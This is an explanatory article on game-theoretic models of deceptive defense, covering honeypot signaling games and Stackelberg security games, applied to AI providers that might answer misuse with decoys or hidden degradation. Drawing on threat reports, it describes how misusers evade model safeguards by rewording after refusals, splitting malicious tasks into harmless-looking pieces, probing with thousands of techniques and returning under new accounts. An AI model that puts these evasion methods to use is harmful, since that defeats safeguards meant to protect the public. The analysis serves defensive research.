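# Deceptive Defense Against Repeated Misuse of AI Models: Game-Theoretic Models and Cases

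## Misuse as a repeated game: the background

A deceptive defense is a security measure that works by making an attacker believe something false. The idea is old in warfare and familiar in computer security, where network administrators set up honeypots, which are fake systems or files meant to attract, delay or study intruders. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to work out when such deception benefits the defender. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) surveys 24 articles that do this.

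Companies that run AI models, here called providers, now face a similar choice. Some users want help that the provider has decided not to give, such as malware, weapons work or dossiers on dissidents. The provider can refuse openly, send a decoy answer (a harmless reply made to look like the forbidden help), or use hidden degradation (secretly giving a weaker answer than the model could). Deception is attractive because an attacker who thinks they have succeeded may stop trying. But attackers come back, compare notes and read the news, and once they know that some answers are fake, they will judge every answer with that in mind. The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, made this a practical question in 2026.

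### What persistent misusers do

Attackers can practice extensively on a model that anyone can use. Each request costs little or nothing, the reply arrives in seconds, and the attacker learns from an open refusal which wording to discard. If each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent one-in-five chance of getting through, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts will all fail only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power).

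Providers' threat reports describe people who work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a user with links to Chinese local security organs asked the model Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but the user prompted again and got workable guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In another, an Iranian operator used free accounts under 16 one-person organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. The operator then split the work into small web-development jobs that looked harmless individually, and the safeguards caught these less reliably. A third attacker was an AI lab engaged in distillation, which is training one model on another's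 answers or reasoning. The lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked.

Bans slow repeat misusers down, though not always for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its developer wrote a test that failed if any such request reached Claude.

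So the attacker need not beat the filter. They can leave. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has a clear example. In mid-October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user went quiet, then returned at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. (The campaign seems to have achieved very little: most of the posts that OpenAI found had almost no engagement.)

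These cases support only limited conclusions, because providers can report only the misuse they catch and Anthropic presents its cases as notable rather than typical. They can't be used to estimate how many would-be misusers give up after one refusal. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but it included only bans with enough detail to study.

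Open refusal also works better than the anecdotes suggest. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using only two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged the help they gave to be mainly clerical. A deceptive defense therefore has to work better than open refusal, not just better than no defense.

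### Refusing, concealing, randomizing, deceiving

A provider that refuses is truthful, because the model declines and the user knows it. A provider that conceals withholds information without replacing it with a falsehood. Claude, for instance, returns a coded reference instead of its raw reasoning, to make the reasoning hard to copy. A provider that randomizes leaves part of its defense to chance. It might send a random 30% of borderline requests to a slower, stricter check, and it could publish that percentage while keeping secret which requests are selected. A provider that deceives tries to plant a false belief, as when the model answers a request for working malware with code that looks right but does nothing.

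The literature often makes these distinctions differently. Pawlick and colleagues adopt a broad definition in which deceiving someone includes preventing them from acquiring a true belief, so hiding and randomizing both count. They use terms from biology to separate hiding what is real ("crypsis") from showing what is false ("mimesis"). For AI models, the narrower sense, mimesis alone, is more useful because it isolates the difficulty specific to deceptive defense. A provider can fully disclose a random check and lose nothing, but it is much less clear whether it can disclose a lie and still benefit from it.

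### Signals and beliefs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. A player may also have private information, meaning something the other player doesn't know. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

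In a signaling game, a sender with private information sends a signal, and a receiver draws inferences from it and acts. Decoy answers fit this pattern. The provider knows whether its filter has flagged a request, and the attacker does not. The signal is the reply, which either looks like help or is plainly a refusal. The attacker then decides whether to act on the reply, perhaps by spending weeks building something from the instructions.

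Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attacker should assign to a reply being real when it looks like help. This is the share of all replies that are real and look like help, divided by the share that look like help, real or not. Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests. The filter misses 20, which get real help, and flags the other 80.

- If the provider openly refuses all 80, every reply that looks like help is real. The signal tells real and fake apart, and game theorists call such an outcome separating.
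- If the provider sends decoys in answer to all 80, every reply looks the same, and the chance that any one of them is real stays at 20%. This is pooling.
- If it refuses 40 and sends decoys to 40, then 60 replies look like help and 20 of them are real. The attacker should put the chance at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing strategy and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, except after signals that nobody sends in the equilibrium. Pawlick and colleagues note that in some of these equilibria the sender can lead the receiver to a specific false belief. Deception can therefore work on an intelligent attacker, and it is stable when neither side gains by departing from it, even though the attacker knows that the policy exists.

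### One guard, two targets

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with too few guards to cover every target. In the model described in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), the defender chooses a probability for each possible placement of the guards, and the attacker learns these probabilities and picks the best response. Assuming that the attacker learns the probabilities is pessimistic but reasonable for AI models, because someone who sends 10,000 requests of one kind can estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share that a provider blocks.

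Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets. An attacker gains 2 from attacking the first target when it is unguarded, 1 from attacking the second when it is unguarded, and nothing from attacking a guarded target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard is at the first target with probability p and at the second otherwise, an attack on the first yields 2(1 − p) on average and an attack on the second yields p.

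| Chance that the guard is at the first target | Attack on the first yields | Attack on the second yields | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Never | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Always protecting the more valuable target gives the attacker a payoff of 1, because the other target is always open. Tossing a fair coin to decide which target to protect also gives the attacker an expected payoff of 1. The best policy protects the more valuable target with a probability p that gives both attacks the same expected payoff. Solving 2(1 − p) = p gives p = 2/3, which limits the attacker's expected payoff to 2/3.

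All of this depends on keeping the day's draw secret. If the attacker could see where the guard stood before choosing, they would gain 1 on two days out of three and 2 on the third, for an average of 4/3, which is worse for the defender than never randomizing. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the general point that randomizing can help the defender only because the attacker responds to the odds and not to the current draw.

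The defender doesn't need to keep the odds secret. An attacker who knows the figure of 2/3 gets 2/3, and one who doesn't know it does no better. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the same holds beyond this example. If the attacker can strike only one target and the defender's possible guard assignments meet a certain condition, the best strategy to commit to publicly is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it remains a sound choice against an attacker who cannot observe it.

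Repeating the game doesn't help the attacker here either, provided that the defender makes a fresh draw each time. An attacker who returns for a hundred days, with perfect records of every earlier day, still averages 2/3 per attack. A filter that always blocks the same wordings does worse because, like a guard who never moves, it leaves the same gap open every time, and an attacker who probes enough will find it.

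### When the attacker knows

Publishing the guard's policy is harmless because nothing in it is false. A provider could try to do the same with decoy answers by disclosing that some answers are fake but not which ones. This suggests testing any deceptive defense by asking whether the deception still benefits the provider when the attacker knows the policy but cannot tell which answers are fake.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 60 replies that look like help are real. If a real answer is worth 10 to the attacker and acting on a fake one wastes work worth 6, then acting on a reply yields an average of 10 × 1/3 − 6 × 2/3, or about −0.67. The attacker does better to give up, so the deception works even when the attacker knows exactly how the provider behaves.

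Suppose the attacker can check each reply before acting on it. If checking always gives the right verdict and costs c, each reply is worth 10/3 − c, so the attacker carries on whenever a check costs less than about 3.3. This verification cost varies enormously, since an attacker can run code in seconds to see whether it works, while a laboratory procedure might take months to fail. Much also depends on the attacker's judge, the model or person that decides whether an answer is real, because a better judge may reject a decoy that a weaker one accepts.

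The calculation also assumes that the attacker never gets better at spotting fakes, which is hard to believe over many attempts. Attackers can learn what decoys look like from each reply they check, share what they learn, and automate the work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until none did. A similar loop for spotting decoys would need a reliable way to score answers, so what attackers learn over time depends partly on how much effort or money each check takes. Still, a policy that passes the test at first may fail it weeks later as attackers learn.

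Decoys can also mislead users who mean no harm. Anthropic acknowledges that a filter cannot reliably determine intent in biology, because the same question may serve a vaccine or a weapon. Even a good filter makes many mistakes when attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests come from attackers, and that the filter flags 90% of those and only 2% of the honest ones. It then flags 90 requests from attackers and 198 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged requests are false positives. Honest users who are openly refused know to rephrase or look elsewhere, but those given a decoy have a wrong answer and every reason to trust it. Judging the account instead of the request does not always avoid this problem. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign on stolen access keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. If the provider had answered everything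 on those keys with decoys, it would have misled the owners as well as the hacktivist.

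## Honeypots: when a suspicious attacker still falls for a decoy

A honeypot works only if intruders take it for a real machine, and competent intruders know that honeypots exist. Network defenders faced this problem long before AI companies did. *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) models it as a signaling game and looks for equilibria in which the defender uses deception and neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. Several later models build on this one.

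### The basic game

Each machine on the network has a type, either real system or honeypot, which is set at random in proportions that both sides know. The defender then chooses a signal by making the machine look like a real system or a honeypot, regardless of its type. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* explores the idea that making a real system look like a honeypot may scare intruders away. The attacker sees only the machine's appearance and decides whether to attack or withdraw.

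Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, simplified the game and kept Carroll and Grosu's payoffs:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | Defender −10, attacker +15 | Defender +1, attacker 0 |
| Honeypot | Defender +5, attacker −22 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

The defender wants attacks on honeypots, where they can study the intruder, and none on real systems. The attacker wants the reverse.

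This conflict rules out a separating equilibrium. If the defender labeled every machine honestly, the attacker would attack only the machines that looked real. The defender could then protect a real system by making it look like a honeypot, which would raise the defender's payoff from −10 to 1. The same argument rules out any other signaling rule that reveals a machine's type.

Pooling equilibria do exist. If all machines look alike, the attacker learns nothing from appearances and has to rely on the known share of honeypots, h. An attack yields 15(1 − h) − 22h on average, which is positive only when h is below 15/37, or about 41%. The attacker therefore attacks every machine when h is below that threshold and none when it is above. The attacker must also respond the same way to the appearance that no machine has, or the defender would gain by changing how some machines look. Bayes' rule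 doesn't restrict beliefs about an appearance that never occurs, so some belief always supports this response.

The defender can also randomize, so that a system's appearance only partly reveals whether it is real. Carroll and Grosu found mixed equilibria like this in their game. But in the simplified version, this partial information can't change what the attacker does, because if one appearance drew more attacks, the defender would give it to every honeypot and the other to every real system, which is the separating pattern again.

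So the disguise only has to stop the attacker from telling machines apart, and the number of honeypots provides the deterrent. To cancel the attacker's gain, the defender here needs 15/22, or about 0.68, honeypots per real system. When the share of honeypots passes 41%, the attacker switches from attacking everything to attacking nothing, and the defender's average payoff per machine jumps from about −3.9 to 0.6.

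The analysis above assumes that disguising a machine doesn't reduce the defender's payoff. A survey by Pawlick and colleagues describes a later model by Çeker and others in which it does, and separating equilibria reappear for some payoffs. With the payoffs above, honest labeling would be stable if disguise reduced the defender's payoff by more than 11 for a real system and more than 5 for a honeypot.

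### When the attacker can sometimes tell

Disguises are imperfect in practice. For example, honeypots often run on virtual machines, which take longer than real hardware to carry out certain instructions, and an attacker can measure the delay. In Carroll and Grosu's model, the attacker can choose to test a machine in exchange for a deduction from their payoff. Pawlick and Zhu replaced the test with what they call evidence, an alarm that is more likely to go off when a machine is disguised than when it isn't. Both sides know the probability in each case. The attacker updates their belief about whether the machine is a honeypot after seeing how it looks, and again after seeing whether the alarm goes off.

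Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) worked out the equilibria of this game in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. In their version, real systems normally look busy and honeypots look idle, but the defender can disguise either as the other. In their main example, a detector catches 90% of disguises and raises a false alarm on 30% of undisguised machines.

When honeypots make up less than about 19% of the network, the attacker ignores the detector. Suppose that 15% of machines are honeypots and the defender makes them all look busy. When the alarm goes off, the chance that the machine is a honeypot is (0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.3), or about 35%. That is below 41%, so the attacker goes ahead. The attacker has good reason to suspect a trap but is still right to go ahead, because most of the alarms are false.

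When more than about 67% of machines are honeypots, the attacker withdraws from every machine, whether or not the detector raises an alarm. At intermediate proportions, no pooling equilibrium holds. If every machine looked busy and the attacker trusted the detector, a disguised honeypot would draw an attack only 10% of the time. An undisguised, idle-looking honeypot could do better, because a false alarm would make the attacker think it was a real system in disguise. The defender therefore has to randomize. When 28% of machines are honeypots, the defender makes about half of them look busy and about 9% of the real systems look idle.

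The attacker also mixes, but only after an alarm. Without an alarm, they assume the machine is what it appears to be. After one, they assume the opposite five times out of six. The attacker therefore hits 75% of the real systems and 25% of the honeypots however the defender presents them, which is why the defender is willing to mix.

These rates make it possible to compare the two games directly. The table gives average payoffs per machine, calculated from the equilibria.

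| Share of honeypots | No detector: defender | No detector: attacker | With detector: defender | With detector: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5 | 11.3 | −8.5 | 11.3 |
| 30% | −5.5 | 3.9 | −4.7 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −3.0 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

When honeypots make up 30% of the network, both the attacker and the defender gain from the attacker's honeypot detector. Both papers found, surprisingly, that a deceptive defender can benefit when the attacker gets better at detecting deception. At this share of honeypots, an attacker without a detector attacks every system, but one with a detector leaves a quarter of the real systems alone. The defender loses some chances to study intruders on honeypots, but losing a real system hurts the defender far more than missing an observation. Pawlick and Zhu found the same effect with a weaker detector, which caught 80% of disguises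 and had a 50% false-alarm rate. With that detector, the defender gained when honeypots made up roughly 30 to 40% of the network.

When half the systems are honeypots, however, the attacker withdraws from everything unless it has the detector. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to eliminate leaks, but this advice suits only a defender who has too few honeypots and can't add more. A defender who can add more is better off if the attacker has no detector, because making the attacker withdraw from everything takes 0.68 honeypots per real system without the detector and about 2.05 with it. The requirement triples because the detector is three times as likely to raise an alarm on a disguised machine as on an undisguised one.

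The detector's mix of errors matters as well as its overall accuracy. The detector in the example is what Pawlick and colleagues call aggressive, meaning the share of disguises it catches is larger than the share of honest machines it clears. Aggressive detectors encourage the defender to signal honestly, while conservative ones, which raise fewer false alarms but miss more disguises, encourage lying. In the researchers' numerical experiments, the attacker did best at a given accuracy when the rates of false alarms and missed disguises were equal.

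### Choosing the number of honeypots

In these models the defender can make a real system look idle at will. A hospital server or a power-grid controller can't look idle just to confuse intruders, because its workload determines how busy it looks. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that a real machine looks busy with a fixed probability, and that the defender controls only the number of honeypots and how often they look busy.

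In the numerical example, an attacker gains 30 from hitting a busy real machine and 10 from hitting a quiet one, but loses 110 on a busy honeypot and 20 on a quiet one. Suppose there are 100 real machines, half of them busy. Attacking all 50 busy machines gains the attacker 1,500, so the threshold for cancelling that gain is 1,500/110, or about 13.6, busy-looking honeypots. Attacking the 50 quiet machines gains 500, so the threshold there is 500/20, or 25, quiet-looking honeypots.

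- With fewer than 13.6 honeypots (12% of the network), the defender makes all of them look busy, and the attacker still attacks everything.
- With between 13.6 and 38.6 honeypots, the attacker hits every quiet machine and 90% of the busy ones.
- With more than 38.6 honeypots (28% of the network), the attacker leaves quiet machines alone but still hits 80% of the busy ones.

Within each range the attacker's behavior doesn't change, so each extra honeypot is worth a fixed amount to the defender: 15 in the lowest range, 5 in the middle one and −5 in the highest, where it only adds upkeep. The best number of honeypots is therefore always at a threshold. In this example the defender's payoff per real machine is about −28 just below the first threshold, −26 just below the second and −18 just above the second, so the defender should use just enough honeypots to pass the second threshold.

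Even then, the attacker keeps hitting most of the busy machines. Faking activity on a honeypot costs the defender 80, and an attack on a busy honeypot gives the defender information worth 100, so faking is worthwhile only if the attacker hits busy machines at least 80% of the time. If the attacker hit them less often, the defender would stop faking activity, nearly all busy machines would be real, and the attacker would start hitting them again.

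Xu and colleagues also report that the first threshold becomes the better choice when real machines look busy more than 79% of the time. This seems to be a mistake, because at 85% their printed payoff expressions for this example give about −33.5 at the first threshold and −28.7 just above the second. The general result that the best ratio lies at a threshold doesn't depend on this claim.

Xu and colleagues also studied whether the players could reach the equilibrium by learning. In fictitious play, each side counts how often the other has taken each action, assumes those frequencies will continue, and chooses the best response. The attacker knows the share of honeypots and how often real machines look busy, so they can use the overall share of busy-looking machines to work out how often honeypots are made to look busy. The defender counts how often each appearance draws an attack.

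Xu and colleagues proved that this process converges to the equilibrium. With real machines' behavior fixed, the defender has two options for a honeypot (busy or quiet) and the attacker has four plans (attack or withdraw after each appearance). An earlier theorem guarantees convergence when one player has two options and the other has any number, provided that certain ties between best responses don't arise. To avoid those ties, the defender has to set the ratio slightly to one side of the threshold, and the proof excludes one exact value for how often real machines look busy. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the attacker's behavior settled after roughly 10,000.

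The proof shows that decoys keep working against an attacker who gradually learns the defender's policy, and that this attacker ends up behaving as the theory predicts. But the attacker in the model never gets better at telling a honeypot from a real machine, and each round presents a newly drawn machine, so nothing they learn about one carries over to the next.

### Decoy answers from an AI provider

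The same arithmetic applies to a provider that sends decoy answers. Suppose, for illustration, that its safeguard misses 5% of misuse attempts and it answers the rest with decoys. Every attempt then gets an answer that looks compliant, and 5% of those answers are real. As with Xu and colleagues' real machines, the provider can't change how the real answers look, because it doesn't know that the safeguard missed those attempts.

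Suppose an attacker gains 10 from using a real answer and loses 2 in wasted work from using a fake one. If an answer has probability q of being real, the expected gain from using it is 10q − 2(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 1/6. When q is 5%, the attacker expects to lose 1.4 per answer used, so an attacker who can't test the answers does better to give up.

The provider doesn't need to answer every caught attempt with a decoy. If it sends decoys to a share d of them and openly refuses the rest, the chance that a compliant-looking answer is real is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95d). That chance falls to 1/6 when d is about 26%.

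That rate works out to five fakes for every real answer, compared with 0.68 honeypots for every real system in the network game. The ratios differ because an intruder who touches a honeypot exposes their methods, while an attacker who gets a fake answer loses only some time. A provider therefore needs a much higher proportion of fakes than a network defender does to achieve the same deterrence.

Using fewer decoys would mislead fewer honest users. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly flags 198 honest requests out of 10,000. Sending decoys to everyone flagged would mislead all 198 users, while sending them to 26% of those flagged would mislead about 52 and openly refuse the rest.

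Suppose the attacker can test each answer before using it, and the test is always right. At full decoy use, a test has a 5% chance of finding an answer worth 10, so testing is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 0.5, and the decoys then fail to deter the attacker. At the 26% rate, one compliant-looking answer in six is real, and testing is worthwhile at any cost below about 1.67. The provider therefore faces a trade-off, because the low rate that protects honest users also makes testing worthwhile over a much wider range of costs. Only a better safeguard can lower the threshold below 0.5, since decoy use is already at its maximum there. If the safeguard missed 1% of attempts, the threshold would fall to 0.1.

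Once the attacker tests for decoys, the decoys reduce the payoff of each attempt by the effort of testing. Under open refusal, the attacker never needs to test and gets 0.5 per attempt on average. With full decoy use and a test that reduces the payoff by 0.1, the attacker gets 0.4. That small reduction probably doesn't justify misleading 198 honest users.

Most tests are imperfect, and a poor one may be worthless. At full decoy use there are 19 fakes for every real answer, nearly four times the five that the provider needs. A test that wrongly passes 20% of fakes and correctly passes 50% of real answers raises the chance that a passed answer is real from 5% to only about 12%, still below the 1/6 the attacker needs to act on it. The attacker would ignore such a test even if it were free. A test that passes 10% of fakes and 70% of real answers raises the chance to 27%, which is enough to act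 on, and is worth up to 0.16 to the attacker. At the 26% decoy rate there are no more fakes than the provider needs, so even the weaker test would be worth up to 0.5.

### What the deterrent rests on

The example's first assumption is that the attacker knows the 5% figure. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about the safeguard, and one who thinks it misses 20% of attempts will act on every answer, even if every blocked attempt returns a decoy. Some attackers would be right to be confident. If an attacker's technique gets past the safeguard 30% of the time, 30% of their compliant-looking answers are real, well above the 1/6 threshold. Decoys may therefore deter ordinary misusers but not the most skilled.

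Testing also has to be costly for a decoy to work, and repetition lowers the cost per answer. The example treats every answer as a separate draw, as the honeypot models treat every machine, but a safeguard that misses one wording will probably miss it again. Suppose that a test costs 3, far too much to be worthwhile for a single answer. An attacker who tries different wordings will need about 20 tests, at a total cost of 60, to find one that works. If that wording keeps working, six real answers cover the cost of the search. A provider can limit this by changing its safeguard often or making it less predictable, so that one success is little help in predicting the next.

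Finally, decoys have to take few resources to deploy. Honeypots don't meet this requirement, and *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* treats them as a limited resource that the defender must place with care. A model can write a decoy answer with very little compute, but giving one to honest users harms the provider.

Full deterrence is unstable here, as it was with the busy honeypots, because each decoy also lowers the provider's payoff. Suppose that this loss is 0.5 per decoy, counting the harm to honest users, and that the provider gains 2 when an attacker wastes effort on one. If attackers stopped acting on answers, no decoy would be worth sending, and the provider would gradually return to open refusals. Attackers would then find that most compliant-looking answers were real again. In equilibrium, the provider sends decoys at the 26% rate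 and attackers act on a quarter of the answers that look compliant. To do better, the provider would have to commit to a decoy policy in advance and keep to it even when no individual decoy seemed worth sending.

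## Announced, secret and misleading defenses in Stackelberg games

A defender who can commit to a policy, as in a Stackelberg game, may announce the odds of each defensive action, hide part of its defense or mislead the attacker. The best choice depends mainly on how closely the attacker's gain matches the defender's loss and on how much the attacker knows.

### Why announcing the odds can help

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a small police station that protects three districts, A, B and C. Suppose the station has two patrol units. An attacker gains 12 from striking an unguarded A or B, 2 from striking an unguarded C, and nothing from striking a guarded district. The police lose whatever the attacker gains. Their best policy is to guard A and B each on 7/8 of days and C on 1/4 of days, so that an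 attack on any district yields 1.5 on average. The police lose this average amount per attack whether or not they announce these odds.

Now suppose the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in C. At the same odds, they gain an average of 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5 from an attack on C, but still lose 1.5 from an attack on A or B. The attacker has no reason to prefer any district, so the police can steer the attack with a small change in the odds. If they announce that they will guard C on 24% of days, and A and B on 88%, the attacker can expect 1.52 from attacking C and 1.44 from attacking A or B. The attacker chooses C, and the police gain 0.4 on average. Smaller changes bring that gain closer to 0.5.

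This plan works only if the police commit to it. If the attacker always struck C, the police would want a unit there every day, and the attacker would expect that. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker strikes C only 37.5% of the time and splits the other attacks between A and B, so the police lose 0.75 on average. In line with *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, the police still guard A, B and C on 7/8, 7/8 and 1/4 of days, so commitment helps them only by changing what the attacker does.

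Von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that, apart from special cases with ties, a leader who commits to a randomized strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game. Intuitively, the leader can always announce the odds they would have played anyway. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave the standard method for finding the best odds. For each target, the defender finds the most favorable odds that still make that target the attacker's best choice, then keeps the best result across all targets.

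### Hiding the strength of the defense

In Guo and colleagues' full example, the station has one unit on half the days and two on the other half. If the police reveal how many units they have, they lose 6 on one-unit days, when they can only split the unit between A and B. They lose 1.5 on two-unit days if there is no special reward for a catch in C, so their average loss is 3.75.

The police could instead put the second unit in plain clothes, so that the attacker sees one unit every day. On two-unit days, the police then guard both A and B. An attack on A or B yields 6 on average on a one-unit day and nothing on a two-unit day, so it averages 3 overall. That is more than the 2 available in C, so the attacker keeps striking A or B, and the police lose only 3 on average.

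If a catch in C is worth 8, announcing becomes better, because the disguise stops the attacker from ever going to C.

| Police gain from a catch in C | Two-unit days: no commitment | Two-unit days: announced odds | Two-unit days: disguised unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

None of this contradicts von Stengel and Zamir, because they compare games in which the attacker has the same information, while a disguised unit takes information away. The police need to hide only how many units are out today. They could publish that they guard A and B on 75% of days overall, and the attacker would still get 3. The police in this model can't pretend to have more units than they do, so they are concealing rather than deceiving in the narrow sense.

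Guo and colleagues proved that when the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains (a zero-sum game), a defender of any strength does at least as well with secrecy as with announced odds. They then generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight defensive resources, varying how closely the game resembled a zero-sum one. On a scale where 0 means unrelated payoffs and 1 means zero-sum, secrecy was better for the defender than announcing the odds above about 0.93. The benefit was smallest for defenders of roughly average strength, because an attacker who can't see how strong the defender is plans for a nearly average one.

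A provider could use secrecy in this way by varying how closely it checks requests and keeping the current level secret. But the result favors secrecy only when misuse is close to zero-sum, and much misuse probably isn't. For example, someone who gets help with malware may earn a little from it and do far more damage.

### Warnings that are mostly false

When an attack harms the defender more than it helps the attacker, both can benefit from avoiding some attacks. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues built a model on this idea in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015). The defender first places guards at random, using odds that the attacker knows. The attacker then approaches a target, and the defender sends a signal about whether a guard is there. The defender commits to both the odds and the rule for sending signals.

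Suppose a guard protects a target on 30% of days. An attacker gains 4 if there is no guard and loses 6 if there is one, so the average gain from attacking is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and the attacker always attacks. The defender then starts announcing that a guard is on duty, on every day when there is one and on 64% of the days when there isn't.

| Out of 100 days | Guard | No guard |
|---|---|---|
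| Warning | 30 | 45 |
| No warning | 0 | 25 |

A warned attacker knows that a guard is present on 30 of the 75 days with warnings, or 40%. The expected payoff from attacking is then 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so the attacker is just willing to leave. Attacks fall from 100 days to 25, even though 60% of the warnings are false.

The attacker still averages a gain of 1 per day, because they now gain 4 on a quarter of the days. The defender benefits because the attacks that stop were worth nothing to the attacker on average but hurt the defender. If the defender loses 5 from a successful attack and gains 2 from a catch, its average payoff rises from −2.9 to −1.25 per day. In a zero-sum version, where the defender loses 4 from a successful attack and gains 6 from a catch, the defender would average −1 per day with or without warnings. Xu and colleagues proved that, in general, the best signaling rule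 leaves the attacker exactly as well off as before and never helps the defender in a zero-sum game.

Signaling can help a lot when the defense is almost strong enough to deter an attack. In their air marshal example, there are 99 marshals for 200 equally important flights. An attacker gains 1 if the flight is unprotected and loses 1 if caught, so an attack is worth only 0.01 on average, which is still enough to attract one. The defender loses 2 if the flight is unprotected and gains 1 from a catch, for an average loss of 0.515. The best signals reduce that loss to 0.02.

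The defender can find the best rule by solving a small optimization problem. Let p be the probability that a guard is present and the defender warns, and q the probability that there is no guard and the defender warns. The defender chooses p and q to get the highest payoff, provided that a warned attacker prefers to leave and an unwarned one prefers to attack. In the example, a warned attacker leaves only if −6p + 4q is zero or less. With p = 0.3, q can be at most 0.45, so the defender can warn on up to 64% of unguarded days. The defender never needs more than two signals, because it can merge any signals that lead to the same action.

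The same method can also lure attackers in. If a guard is present on half of all days, the attacker expects to lose 1 by attacking and stays away. Suppose the target is a fake, so the defender loses nothing if it is attacked, and a catch is worth 3 to the defender. The defender can stay silent on every unguarded day and on two-thirds of the guarded ones. The chance of a guard on a silent day is then 40%, which makes the attacker just willing to attack. The defender gains 1 per day on average instead of nothing.

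Unlike many decoy answers, these signals still work when the attacker knows the policy, because the calculation assumes the attacker knows it. The attacker understands that most warnings are false but can't tell which ones are true, so they still have no better option than to leave.

It does require commitment, however, because on any unguarded day the defender would rather give the warning. If it warned every day, the warning would carry no information, the payoff from attacking would return to 1 and the attacker would ignore the warning. Even raising the rate of false warnings from 64% to 65% would make attacking after a warning slightly profitable. The attacker therefore has to believe the stated rate, and Guo and colleagues object that this requires unlimited surveillance. An attacker who leaves after a warning never finds out whether it was true.

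Repeated attempts create a further problem, because in the example silence always means that no guard is present. An attacker who needs only one success can keep approaching until no warning comes, which takes four tries on average, and then attack without risk. Without warnings, the same attacker would face a 30% chance of being caught on the first attack. For AI models, where a new request costs almost nothing, such a policy could help the most persistent attackers. A provider could make one random draw per account instead of one per request, but attackers can open more accounts.

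Researchers have since adapted the idea to drones that signal to poachers, and tested whether people heed warnings that are often false. An uncontrolled leak is more dangerous than a planned signal. *Security Games with Information Leakage*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, models an attacker who partly observes where the guards actually are, and a defender who can't choose what the attacker sees.

### Naive and aware attackers

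A warning policy can be public, but many deceptive defenses rely on the attacker's ignorance. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when the defender misjudges how much the attacker knows. In its game, the defender decides what each machine on a network shows a scanner, and the attacker scans the network and then attacks one machine. The defender uses a single fixed arrangement because administrators rarely reconfigure networks. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

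An aware attacker knows exactly how the defender has disguised the network but can't tell apart machines that look the same. A naive attacker chooses targets by how they look, based on fixed preferences that the defender knows.

Their small example has three machines, worth 10, 0 and 6 to an attacker. The defender can make the worthless machine look like either of the others, but can't make the two valuable ones look alike. Suppose a naive attacker always prefers machines that look like the one worth 6. The table shows the defender's average loss.

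| Worthless machine looks like | Against a naive attacker | Against an aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The machine worth 6 | 3 | 10 |
| The machine worth 10 | 6 | 6 |

Disguising the worthless machine as the one worth 6 works well against a naive attacker, who hits the worthless machine half the time. But an aware attacker knows that no other machine is disguised as the one worth 10, and attacks that one. Disguising the worthless machine as the one worth 10 instead limits the loss to 6, whether or not the attacker is aware. In this example, the first disguise is better only if fewer than 43% of attackers are aware. That share can rise suddenly, because a single leak can inform many attackers.

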